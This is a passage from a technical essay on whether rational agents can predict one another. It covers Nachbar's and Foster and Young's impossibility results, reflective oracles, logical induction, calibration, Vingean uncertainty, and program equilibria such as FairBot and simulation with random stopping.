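John Nachbar objected that players in many games cannot easily satisfy the condition. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates the objection with a natural set of beliefs. Suppose each player in matching pennies thinks the other is tossing a biased coin, and tries to learn the bias. If the evader starts by treating every bias as equally likely and then sees six heads in ten rounds, it forecasts heads with probability 7/12, so its best reply is to show tails for certain. The predictor reasons in the same way and also picks one side for certain. Neither player randomizes, except perhaps in a tie. As the record grows, each switches between heads and tails according to a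 rule that the other's beliefs exclude.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why trying to repair the beliefs by adding the missing strategy can go on forever. If the evader adds the predictor's actual strategy to its beliefs, the evader's best reply may change to one that the predictor has not considered. If the predictor then adds that strategy, its best reply may change too. The repair works only if the players find a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

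Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005 show that no set can do this and also meet some other reasonable requirements. They cover games such as matching pennies, in which no move is always at least as good as the others and a player can secure less with a fixed move than its opponent could hold it to. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize them, no set of strategies has all of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict any strategy in the set.
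- The set contains simple variations on its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- The set contains a best reply, or nearly a best reply, to each player's beliefs.

The conflict follows from the earlier diagonal argument, applied to beliefs instead of programs. Suppose the evader uses a deterministic strategy *s* from the set, and *s* is nearly a best reply to its beliefs. Because the set contains simple variations, it also contains a predictor strategy that works out the move *s* will make and shows the same side. If the evader could learn to predict this copycat, it would start winning nearly every round. But the copycat matches *s* every time, so the evader never wins and therefore can't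 learn to predict it.

### Ice cream, chips and the eleventh round

Nachbar's result leaves open whether players who have unusual beliefs, or who learn without using Bayes's rule, could do better. Dean Foster, a statistician, and Peyton Young, an economist, ruled this out for a class of games in which the players do not know each other's payoffs.

Their example is matching pennies with different prizes. If both players show heads, the evader buys the predictor an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If the predictor shows heads and the evader tails, the predictor buys the evader a Coke. If the predictor shows tails and the evader heads, the predictor buys the evader a bag of chips. They play once a day, their tastes never change, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose first that each cares only about that day's prize. After ten days the record is as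 follows.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | H | T | T | H | H | H | T | H | T | H |
| Evader | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H |

The evader has alternated throughout, and the predictor has matched it five days in a row. The pattern suggests the evader will show tails on day 11, so the predictor will certainly show tails too. But if the evader is also good at forecasting, it expects the predictor to show tails and shows heads, which makes the predictor's forecast wrong. Any other confident forecast fails in the same way, because if both players are certain to show a particular side, the loser would have chosen differently had it forecast correctly.

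Both forecasts can be right only if at least one player intends to randomize and the other knows the probabilities. Foster and Young count a forecast as good if it comes close to the probabilities the counterpart intends to use, even if it doesn't predict the actual move.

A player who optimizes exactly will randomize only if both sides are equally good. Suppose that the record leads the evader to expect heads with probability 0.127. It is then indifferent only if

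0.127 × *u*(buying a cone) + 0.873 × *u*(eating chips) = 0.127 × *u*(drinking a coke) + 0.873 × *u*(buying a shake),

where *u* measures how much the evader likes each outcome. If its tastes are random draws from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. Once the other three numbers are fixed, only one value for the chips will do.

The evader could have made a forecast other than 0.127, but the number of possible forecasts is limited. Each day has four possible outcomes, so ten days have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible records. Given the evader's initial beliefs and way of learning, each record produces one forecast and therefore one equation. The chance of satisfying any of these equations is still zero, even when the equations for every later day are included. So neither player ever randomizes, and on every day at least one of them has a bad forecast.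 If the prizes are worth about the same, that day's loser gave the counterpart's move a probability of at most about one-half, although the move was certain.

### Players who look ahead

James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who also care about the future, if each discounts later payoffs by a constant factor. Such players could respond to each other in complicated ways without randomizing, and might then predict each other at least some of the time.

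The theorem starts from a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the moves. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a random amount drawn from a small continuous range. Each player learns its own payoffs but not the other's. Both know how the changes were drawn, see each other's moves and always optimize exactly. If the range is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning its average squared forecasting error does not go to zero. Play also does not come close to equilibrium. The result holds for any initial beliefs and any way of learning from the moves.

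The proof supposes that both players do learn, and derives a contradiction.

1. There must be a long stretch of rounds in which both forecasts are very probably accurate. The payoffs nearly cancel, and each player can secure about 0 by tossing a fair coin, so neither can expect to average much more than 0.
2. If one player were almost certain to show a particular side, the other would foresee it, win that round and toss fair coins afterwards. This would bring more than the first step allows. Both players must therefore randomize in every round of the stretch.
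3. A player who randomizes throughout the stretch must be indifferent between showing heads in all of its rounds and showing tails in all of them, with the best possible play afterwards. If the stretch is long enough, the advantage of heads rises steadily with how much the player likes the outcomes that heads can bring. With everything else fixed, at most one value produces an exact tie, and the probability of drawing that value is zero.

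Accurate beliefs about people in general do not prevent this failure. Suppose each player knows exactly how often, among all the opponents who might have produced a given record, the next move would be heads. Foster and Young's theorem still applies. The forecast may be right on average over those opponents, but the one the player actually faces will show a particular side with certainty.

Young (2008), in *Understanding Strategic Learning through Game Theory and Agent-Based Modeling*, sums up the result by saying that a rational agent's learning can be too complex for other rational agents to learn. The day-11 argument, however, does not depend on complexity. The forecasts would fail even if both players used very simple rules, because each player acts on its own.

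The evader's private tastes serve the same purpose here as private randomness did for Holmes. The exact value of a taste has infinitely many digits, so it can serve as a secret seed that never runs out. If the evader's tastes could take only 2⁵⁰ possible values, a predictor with unlimited computing power who knew how the evader learned could treat them as a 50-bit seed and make at most 50 errors.

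### What changes if players optimize only approximately

Foster and Young do not consider players who ignore very small gains, and for such players the difficulty can disappear. Suppose the usual payoffs of one penny change by at most a hundredth of a penny, and both players toss fair coins and forecast that the other will do the same. Both forecasts are exactly right, and a player could gain at most a hundredth of a penny per round by switching to its preferred side. An exact optimizer would switch, and mutual prediction would break down, but a player who ignores gains that small would keep tossing the coin.

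Foster and Young proved their theorem for small changes in the payoffs. The smaller the changes, the less a player loses by tossing a fair coin, so the theorem depends on the difference between a tiny gain and no gain. Players who use the no-regret method described earlier do not optimize exactly. In ordinary matching pennies, their probabilities depend only on the record of past moves and change in small steps, so a counterpart who knows the method can compute them exactly.

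This reply is weaker if the players' tastes differ a lot. The evader's equilibrium mixture depends on how much the predictor likes cones and shakes. The evader doesn't know this, so a fair coin may then be a poor choice. Nachbar's theorem also covers players whose responses are only nearly best, so they still have to give up one of its other requirements. The fair-coin players give up variety, since each considers only one strategy for the other.

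### Oracles for programs that use the oracle

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described the reflective oracle, which answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. Programs that share such an oracle can predict each other without simulation.

A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a given program, run on a given input, will show heads with a probability greater than a number *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, with any fixed probability. The program may use random bits and consult the same oracle.

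Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of showing heads is greater than 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never show heads, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always show heads, and the answer would again be wrong. If it answered yes 60% of the time, the program would show heads 40% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. The oracle's answers are consistent only if it says yes exactly half the time. The program then shows heads with probability 1/2, which is the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies.

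Such an oracle exists because of a fixed-point theorem. One starts with any set of answers, works out how every program would behave if it received them, and asks which answers would be right for that behavior. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one set of answers is right for the behavior it produces. (Game theorists use the ordinary version to prove that equilibria exist.)

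A player can find another program's probabilities by questioning the oracle, halving the remaining interval each time as the fast estimator did. The player never runs the other program, so simulations don't nest. If a program might run forever without making a move, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible moves consistently with its other answers.

### A set of strategies that contains its own best replies

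Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to build a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one.

1. List all programs that can consult the oracle. Each gives a strategy, and together they include every strategy that an ordinary program can play.
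2. Give each strategy on the list a positive probability. With the oracle's help, a program can play the resulting mixture, so the mixture is also on the list.
3. Find a best reply to that mixture. To compare heads with tails, a player writes a program that shows heads with probability 1/2 plus half the advantage of heads, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer identifies the better move, and in a tie the oracle chooses.

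The best reply is therefore a program on the list, and any player who uses the mixture as its prior gives that program a positive probability. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability, even though each simply picks the action that looks best and lets the oracle break ties.

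Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the set because it contains a randomizing strategy with no deterministic counterpart. In round *t*, this strategy queries the oracle about program number *t* and does the opposite of what the answer indicates. Every deterministic strategy on the list has a number, and in the round with that number it makes a move that the randomizing strategy never makes. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because it requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range, and Wyeth and colleagues' players can have only payoffs that programs can compute. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs just enough to make two moves equal in value.

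Wyeth and colleagues also cover games whose rules the players do not know, including games in which they do not at first know that anyone else is playing. A player who always does what looks best may never discover a mistake, because the experiments that would reveal it seem too dangerous. The players therefore use Thompson sampling. Each draws a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. For any margin ε, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1.

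### How far this is from a program anyone could run

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. This means some program produces a series of guesses that converge to the right answer. The program does not indicate how close its current guess is or when its guesses will stop changing.

The halting problem is limit-computable in this sense. One can guess that a program will run forever and change the guess if it halts. For every program, the guess is eventually right, but as long as it remains "runs forever", there is no general way to tell whether it is final. For programs up to length *n*, the wait until every guess is right grows faster than any computable function of *n*. Wyeth and colleagues are correct that one can approximate their strategies as closely as one likes, but a player with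 a deadline has to act on the current approximation without any bound on its error.

The players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they settle the undetermined cases differently, so players who share one have in effect already agreed on how to resolve every tie and every endless computation. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Rivals have no obvious reason to share an oracle. Even if they ran the same approximation, they could get different answers by stopping it at different times.

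Meulemans and colleagues replace the reflective oracle with one that answers questions about a single forecast, such as whether the next symbol in a history has a probability above *p* of being a 1. The forecast is a mixture over all programs that may consult this same oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists. Programs that stop producing symbols no longer contribute to the forecast, so the oracle does not have to supply moves for them. But all players must start with the same beliefs, and each may ask only a limited number of questions per move, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

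These players forecast their own moves together with everyone else's, so a player may treat its own choice as evidence about how a similar player will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such a player expects the copy to make the same choice, and therefore cooperates. Players who predict each other well therefore need not end up in the usual kind of equilibrium, in which each treats the other's strategy as independent of its own choice.

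### Learning efficiently against small automata

If the counterpart is a small machine that does not try to model the predictor, real programs can learn to play against it. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) calls a learner efficient if it soon does almost as well as the best possible strategy against that opponent. The number of rounds the learner needs may grow only as a fixed power of the opponent's size and of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed shortfall in the learner's average payoff. Its computing time per round may grow only as a fixed power of the number of rounds played.

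Some opponents with long memories are easy to predict. Suppose the players repeatedly decide whether to sign a contract, and the opponent signs only while the share of rounds in which both have signed is below some secret threshold. A finite automaton might need a huge number of states to play this simple rule. The learner tracks the range that must contain the threshold and acts as if the threshold were in the middle. Each error cuts the range at least in half. The shares after *N* rounds are fractions with denominators of at most *N*, so the range cannot become narrower than about 1/*N*². The learner therefore makes fewer than 2 log₂ *N* errors, or fewer than 40 in a million rounds.

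Accurate prediction is not always enough to do well. In matching pennies, a player who knows the opponent's next move wins the round, but in the contract game, the learner earns 1 if both players sign and 0 otherwise, so it earns nothing when it correctly predicts that the opponent will refuse. It has to lead the opponent into a state in which the opponent will sign. Freund and colleagues describe opponents that sign only if, a certain number of rounds ago, they signed and the learner did not. If the learner always signs, such an opponent soon stops signing for good, and the learner earns nothing more. Their algorithm alternates between refusing to sign, so that the opponent will sign later, and signing to collect payoffs. It earns at least half of the best possible average.

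Their main result concerns an opponent that is a coin-tossing automaton. In each state, the automaton chooses its move by tossing a coin with a bias specific to that state, and the learner's move determines the next state. The learner sees the moves but not the states. It explores, builds an approximate copy of the automaton, and then repeats the sequence of moves that would earn the most against the copy. This works efficiently in any game with two moves per player, provided that random moves by the learner are likely to reach every state within a reasonable number of rounds.

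Without that condition, learning can take exponentially long. For example, an opponent in matching pennies might have 100 states, flipping a fair coin in the first 99 and always showing heads in the last. To reach the last state, the learner must make 99 particular moves in a row. Until then, it can only break even on average, and it sees nothing that helps it tell which of the roughly 6 × 10²⁹ possible sequences is the right one.

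If the automaton also chooses its next state at random, even a complete description of it may not help. Freund and colleagues prove that approximating the best payoff against a given automaton of this kind is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest of these problems have no efficient solution. Opponents that compute pseudorandom moves from recent play also defeat efficient learners, if the necessary cryptography exists.

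Even in the favorable cases, the learner must be much larger than its opponent. To copy a 100-state automaton with two possible inputs, the learner must record which state follows each combination of state and input. That takes about 1,330 bits, not counting the coins' biases, so the learner, counted as an automaton, has at least about 2¹³³⁰ states. The opponent has only 100 states, so it cannot copy the learner in the same way. Two learners of this kind could not copy each other either, because each would have to be larger than the other.

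## Predicting results without predicting moves

A player who cannot copy its counterpart may still be able to predict the result of their game. Someone playing a much stronger chess player expects to lose but cannot say which moves will beat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of artificial intelligence, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a mind far more capable than a human's, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

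Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match.

1. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could make that move.
2. Anyone who made Deep Blue's move in every position would play as well as Deep Blue.

A player worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all its moves. The first premise holds only if the predictor has the same deadline as the program. Deep Blue's programmers could in principle have predicted every move by working through its code by hand, but not within the time limits of a game.

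Being able to recognize a good move, which is often easier than finding one, is not enough to predict it. A club player who would never have found a sacrifice may see its point once it is on the board, but a prediction has to come before the move. If the club player could recognize the best of the thirty or so legal moves in advance, they could also play it, and they would not be the weaker player. When there are too many options to go through, recognition doesn't help. For example, anyone can check by multiplication whether two primes are the factors of a 600-digit number. They can therefore predict that a counterpart who knows how to factor it will name two numbers that pass the check, but not which numbers those will be.

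The conclusion also applies only to predicting *all* of a stronger player's moves. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal, or when the grandmaster always opens the same way, and the argument puts no limit on how many such moves there are. If someone predicts each of a stronger player's moves with 90% accuracy and the errors are independent, they will foresee all 40 of that player's moves in a game only about 1.5% of the time. They will miss four on average, and those four may decide the game.

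Playing as well as someone does not make their moves predictable either. *predicting chess and horses* (2019) looks at games between evenly matched players, in positions where at least ten moves were within a quarter of a pawn of the best. The players chose the top-ranked move in under 18% of these positions and a move ranked below tenth in 24%. A forecaster who always predicted the top-ranked move would be wrong in more than four out of five of these positions, although a player who always made that move would presumably beat these players.

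### Where the forecast of the result comes from

Arbital's second example separates predicting moves from predicting results. In it, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves at every turn, and another program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from your probabilities. You then make the same forecast of the next move for both programs but different forecasts of the result. If you know so little that you give each of the 20 legal opening moves a 5% probability, and keep treating all legal moves as equally likely, RandomBlue plays at random and almost anyone can beat it.

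If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

With unlimited computing power, you could follow your move probabilities through every continuation to the end of the game, and identical move forecasts would have to give identical result forecasts. Nobody can do this for chess, so your expectation that Deep Blue will win must come from something else, such as its record or the knowledge that it chooses moves for their chances of winning.

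Chess ratings use only the results of past games. In Arpad Elo's system, a player rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. The expected score is 0.5 for equal ratings and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for a player rated 400 points higher. The last column of the table shows the entropy of the result assuming no draws, in which case the expected score is the probability of winning.

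| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Uncertainty about the winner, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can use the players' ratings to forecast results. These forecasts are most informative when the ratings are far apart, which is also when the weaker player is least able to follow the stronger one's reasoning. Equal ratings don't favor either player in a single game, but the total over many games is still fairly predictable. In a hundred games without draws, each player will probably score between 40 and 60.

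This pattern depends on the game. In matching pennies, a weak player who chooses by flipping a coin breaks even on average against anyone, so an opponent's greater skill does not make the result easier to predict. Two players who have mastered tic-tac-toe will always draw. Each has an expected score of 0.5, as with any equal players, but the result is certain. Arbital makes a similar exception for simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best play and nobody can improve on it.

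### Probabilities for computations that nobody has run

A counterpart's next move may be the output of a known program that is too slow to run in time. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything.

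*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces perfect consistency with a condition a computer can meet. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day the reasoner sets its prices while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

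Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a reasoner in two steps.

1. Combine more and more of the efficient traders into a single large trader, with a cap on each one's losses and smaller weights for those further down the list.
2. On day *n*, search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

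The large trader's total gain stays below $1. It would be unlimited if any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, so none of them can.

Suppose a counterpart's program always shows heads, but its move in round *n* takes 2ⁿ days to compute. The inductor learns to price heads in round *n* close to $1 by day *n*. Otherwise a trader could buy whenever the price was below, say, 95 cents, wait for the computation to finish, collect the dollar and repeat. If heads comes up half the time and no efficient strategy can pick out rounds where it is more common, the price approaches 50 cents. That is also the right price for a well-made pseudorandom sequence, even though every move is already determined.

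A logical inductor can also defer to its later self, which knows more than it does. Its current probability for a statement approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later, even though it cannot foresee what it will conclude after more thought. Roughly, if it learned that its later self would give a statement more than 95%, it would give the statement at least 95% now. This is much as a chess player can trust Deep Blue to choose good moves without knowing what they will be.

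Diagonalization seems to threaten any such reasoner, because a statement can refer to its own price. Suppose the statement for day *n* is "on day *n*, the price of this statement is below 80 cents." Traders who see how this works buy at 30 cents, because the statement is then true, and sell at 95 cents, because it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents as *n* grows. It gets so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, partly because the rules require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. If the share of these statements that are true converges, it converges to 80%.

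With the threshold at 50 cents, this is matching pennies against an evader who shows heads exactly when the predictor gives heads less than 50%. The inductor's probability of heads approaches 1/2, which is a sensible estimate. But if it must guess, and guesses heads whenever that probability is at least 1/2, it will be wrong in every round. It needs to randomize its guesses with a private coin to break even.

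Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical." All these results hold eventually, but, as with the approximations to a reflective oracle, no program can compute in general how long it will take for the price of a provable statement to come close to $1 and stay there. The theory still establishes that one can have sensible beliefs about a computation without running it.

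### Calibration against any sequence

Forecasters often aim for calibration, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. By the usual diagonal argument, an adversary who controls the weather can prevent a forecaster who doesn't randomize from being calibrated. The adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

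Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomize can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the method and sees all earlier forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual setting as one where the adversary sees everything except the forecaster's random draws.

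*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be well calibrated against any adversary. It treats forecasting as a zero-sum game in which the forecaster loses by being badly calibrated. If the adversary had to announce its mixed strategy first, the forecaster could compute the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest percentage point, and be well calibrated after enough days (many more than a million, in this version). By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do equally well without the announcement or any knowledge of the weather.

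An example in *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that calibrated forecasts can carry little information. It rains every other day. One forecaster sees the pattern and alternates between 100% and 0%, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. A third alternates between 75% and 25%, and is not calibrated despite knowing exactly which days will be rainy. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, distinguishes the three forecasters. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Lower is better for all three scores.

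| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75%, 25%, 75%, 25% … | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

If the forecasts are for heads instead of rain, the first and third forecasters win every round of matching pennies against an evader who alternates, while the second breaks even. The third forecaster's calibration error is easy to correct by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that this correction removes the calibration error from the Brier score in the long run, on any sequence. No relabeling of the forecasts helps the second forecaster, who gives the same forecast every day.

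Stricter tests can also fail to detect ignorance. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass. For every such test, there is a randomized strategy that is just as likely to pass, whatever the weather does, and using it requires knowing the test but nothing about the weather. Comparing two forecasters' Brier scores on the same days is still informative, as the table shows.

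### What an outside observer can see

Foster and Young showed that exact optimizers with private tastes may never learn to predict each other. They add that an observer may still find clear regularities in the players' average behavior. Their example is fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player forecasts the counterpart's next move from the frequencies of its past moves and plays the best reply to that forecast. In matching pennies, both players' frequencies of heads and tails approach one-half, as in equilibrium.

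The players themselves forecast badly. Suppose the evader has shown heads 5,010 times and tails 4,990 times, so the predictor guesses heads. If the predictor has also shown heads more often than tails, the evader keeps showing tails, and the predictor loses 20 rounds in a row before the evader's totals are level. Throughout those rounds, the predictor's forecast stays within a fraction of a percentage point of 50%, even though the evader is certain to show tails. Like the forecaster who says 50% every day, the predictor gets the overall frequency right but misses the pattern in the moves.

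Foster and Vohra found a similar regularity for players who use any calibrated forecasts and choose the best reply to them. In the long run, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator could draw the joint moves at random and tell each player only its own move, and neither would gain by disobeying. Matching pennies has only one correlated equilibrium, in which each of the four combinations of moves occurs in a quarter of the rounds. An observer can predict these frequencies without knowing how either player forecasts.

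An observer who knows that both players use fictitious play can usually work out their next moves from the record of past moves, because the rule uses no randomness except perhaps to break ties. The observer's prediction stays correct because neither player responds to it. Either player could make the same calculation, but would then want to act on it, and would no longer be following the rule that made the calculation correct.

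## Counterparts that gain from being predictable

Many counterparts gain from being predicted correctly. A borrower wants the lender to foresee repayment, and a player in the prisoner's dilemma may want the other player to foresee cooperation, if the other will cooperate only when it expects cooperation in return. Diagonal arguments do not apply to such counterparts, because they have no reason to reverse the prediction. By contrast, an evader in matching pennies loses whenever the predictor is right, so it uses anything it learns about a prediction to falsify it.

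Accurate prediction alone does not produce cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who foresees cooperation gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a player who foresees defection gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. To cooperate, the players need a way to make each one's choice depend on how the other chooses.

### Programs that read each other

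In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, from which no player gains by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation with a one-line program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets 3. If only one does, that program defects and the other player gets at most 1. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described such programs in the 1980s.

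The same idea works in any finite game. Each program contains a strategy for every player and a punishment for anyone who submits a different text. Tennenholtz proves that the players can reach any payoffs that independent mixed strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least its minmax payoff. In matching pennies, only a payoff of 0 to each player, the value of the game, meets this condition, so the players gain nothing by using such programs.

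These programs only recognize exact copies of themselves and don't predict how any other program will behave, which makes them fragile. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra space, or if one says "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" and the other states the same rule in the opposite order. Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

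Later work looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. Researchers call these programs "robust", though Oesterheld concedes that nobody has formalized robustness as a solution concept.

### Simulation that stops at random

Two programs that simulate each other and copy the result never produce a move, because their simulations nest without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates without simulating with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move.

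Let *N* be the average number of runs when two such programs meet, counting the original run of one of them. Each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so *N* = 1 + (1 − ε)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs. The chain exceeds 100 runs with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and continues forever with probability 0. The last run cooperates outright and every earlier run copies that move, so both programs always cooperate.

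Oesterheld's program cooperates 5% of the time against a program that always defects. The defector's average payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, well below the 3 it could have had by cooperating. A smaller ε lowers the defector's payoff but makes the chain longer. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a repeated-game strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

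Twenty runs take about twenty times as long as one only if each program can call the other directly. If each level had to interpret the one below it, with the 50-fold slowdown used earlier, the work would grow with depth faster than the probability of reaching that depth would shrink. The average running time would then be infinite, although the programs would still halt with probability 1.

With three players, the method can fail even without this overhead. Each run that doesn't stop must simulate two others, so with ε = 0.05 a run starts 1.9 new runs on average. The probability *x* that the whole process ends is the smaller solution of *x* = 0.05 + 0.95*x*², which is about 5%. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs one shared sequence of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε sets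 the simulation depth for every program. Each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so each level is closer to the end. The players can then reach any payoffs above their minmax levels. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces simulation with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can express claims about programs because their texts can be encoded as numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while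 FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to move first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do. All of them either gave the wrong answer at first or reached the right one by an invalid argument.

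The reason is a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Here P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot then cooperates, so P is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning from the two texts, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
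4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P. The FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and the two together yield a proof of P. Since the system proves that P is true if provable, P is true. This reasoning shows that if S is provable, then P is true, which is what S means. So S is provable, and P follows.

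The theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects, both will defect, by the same four steps.

FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters, so the proof of cooperation must fit within that limit. The argument is the same for every *k* except where *k* itself appears, which takes only about log *k* digits to write. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and Critch shows that the two programs cooperate for every *k* above some threshold. If *k* is too small for any proof to fit, they defect.

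Equals can predict each other by proof because neither has to complete the other's search. Searching all proofs of a million characters would take far too long, but a short argument can establish how the search ends. The time hierarchy theorem does not rule out such shortcuts for particular counterparts. The predictions must also remain true when the players act on them. This is impossible in matching pennies, so no sound system can prove each player's move to the other if both act on the proofs.

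Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and somewhat different axioms, differences that would make a textual comparison fail. The four steps also work if one program uses Oesterheld's random stopping instead of proof, as long as the axioms can handle its probabilities. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines such mixed pairs.

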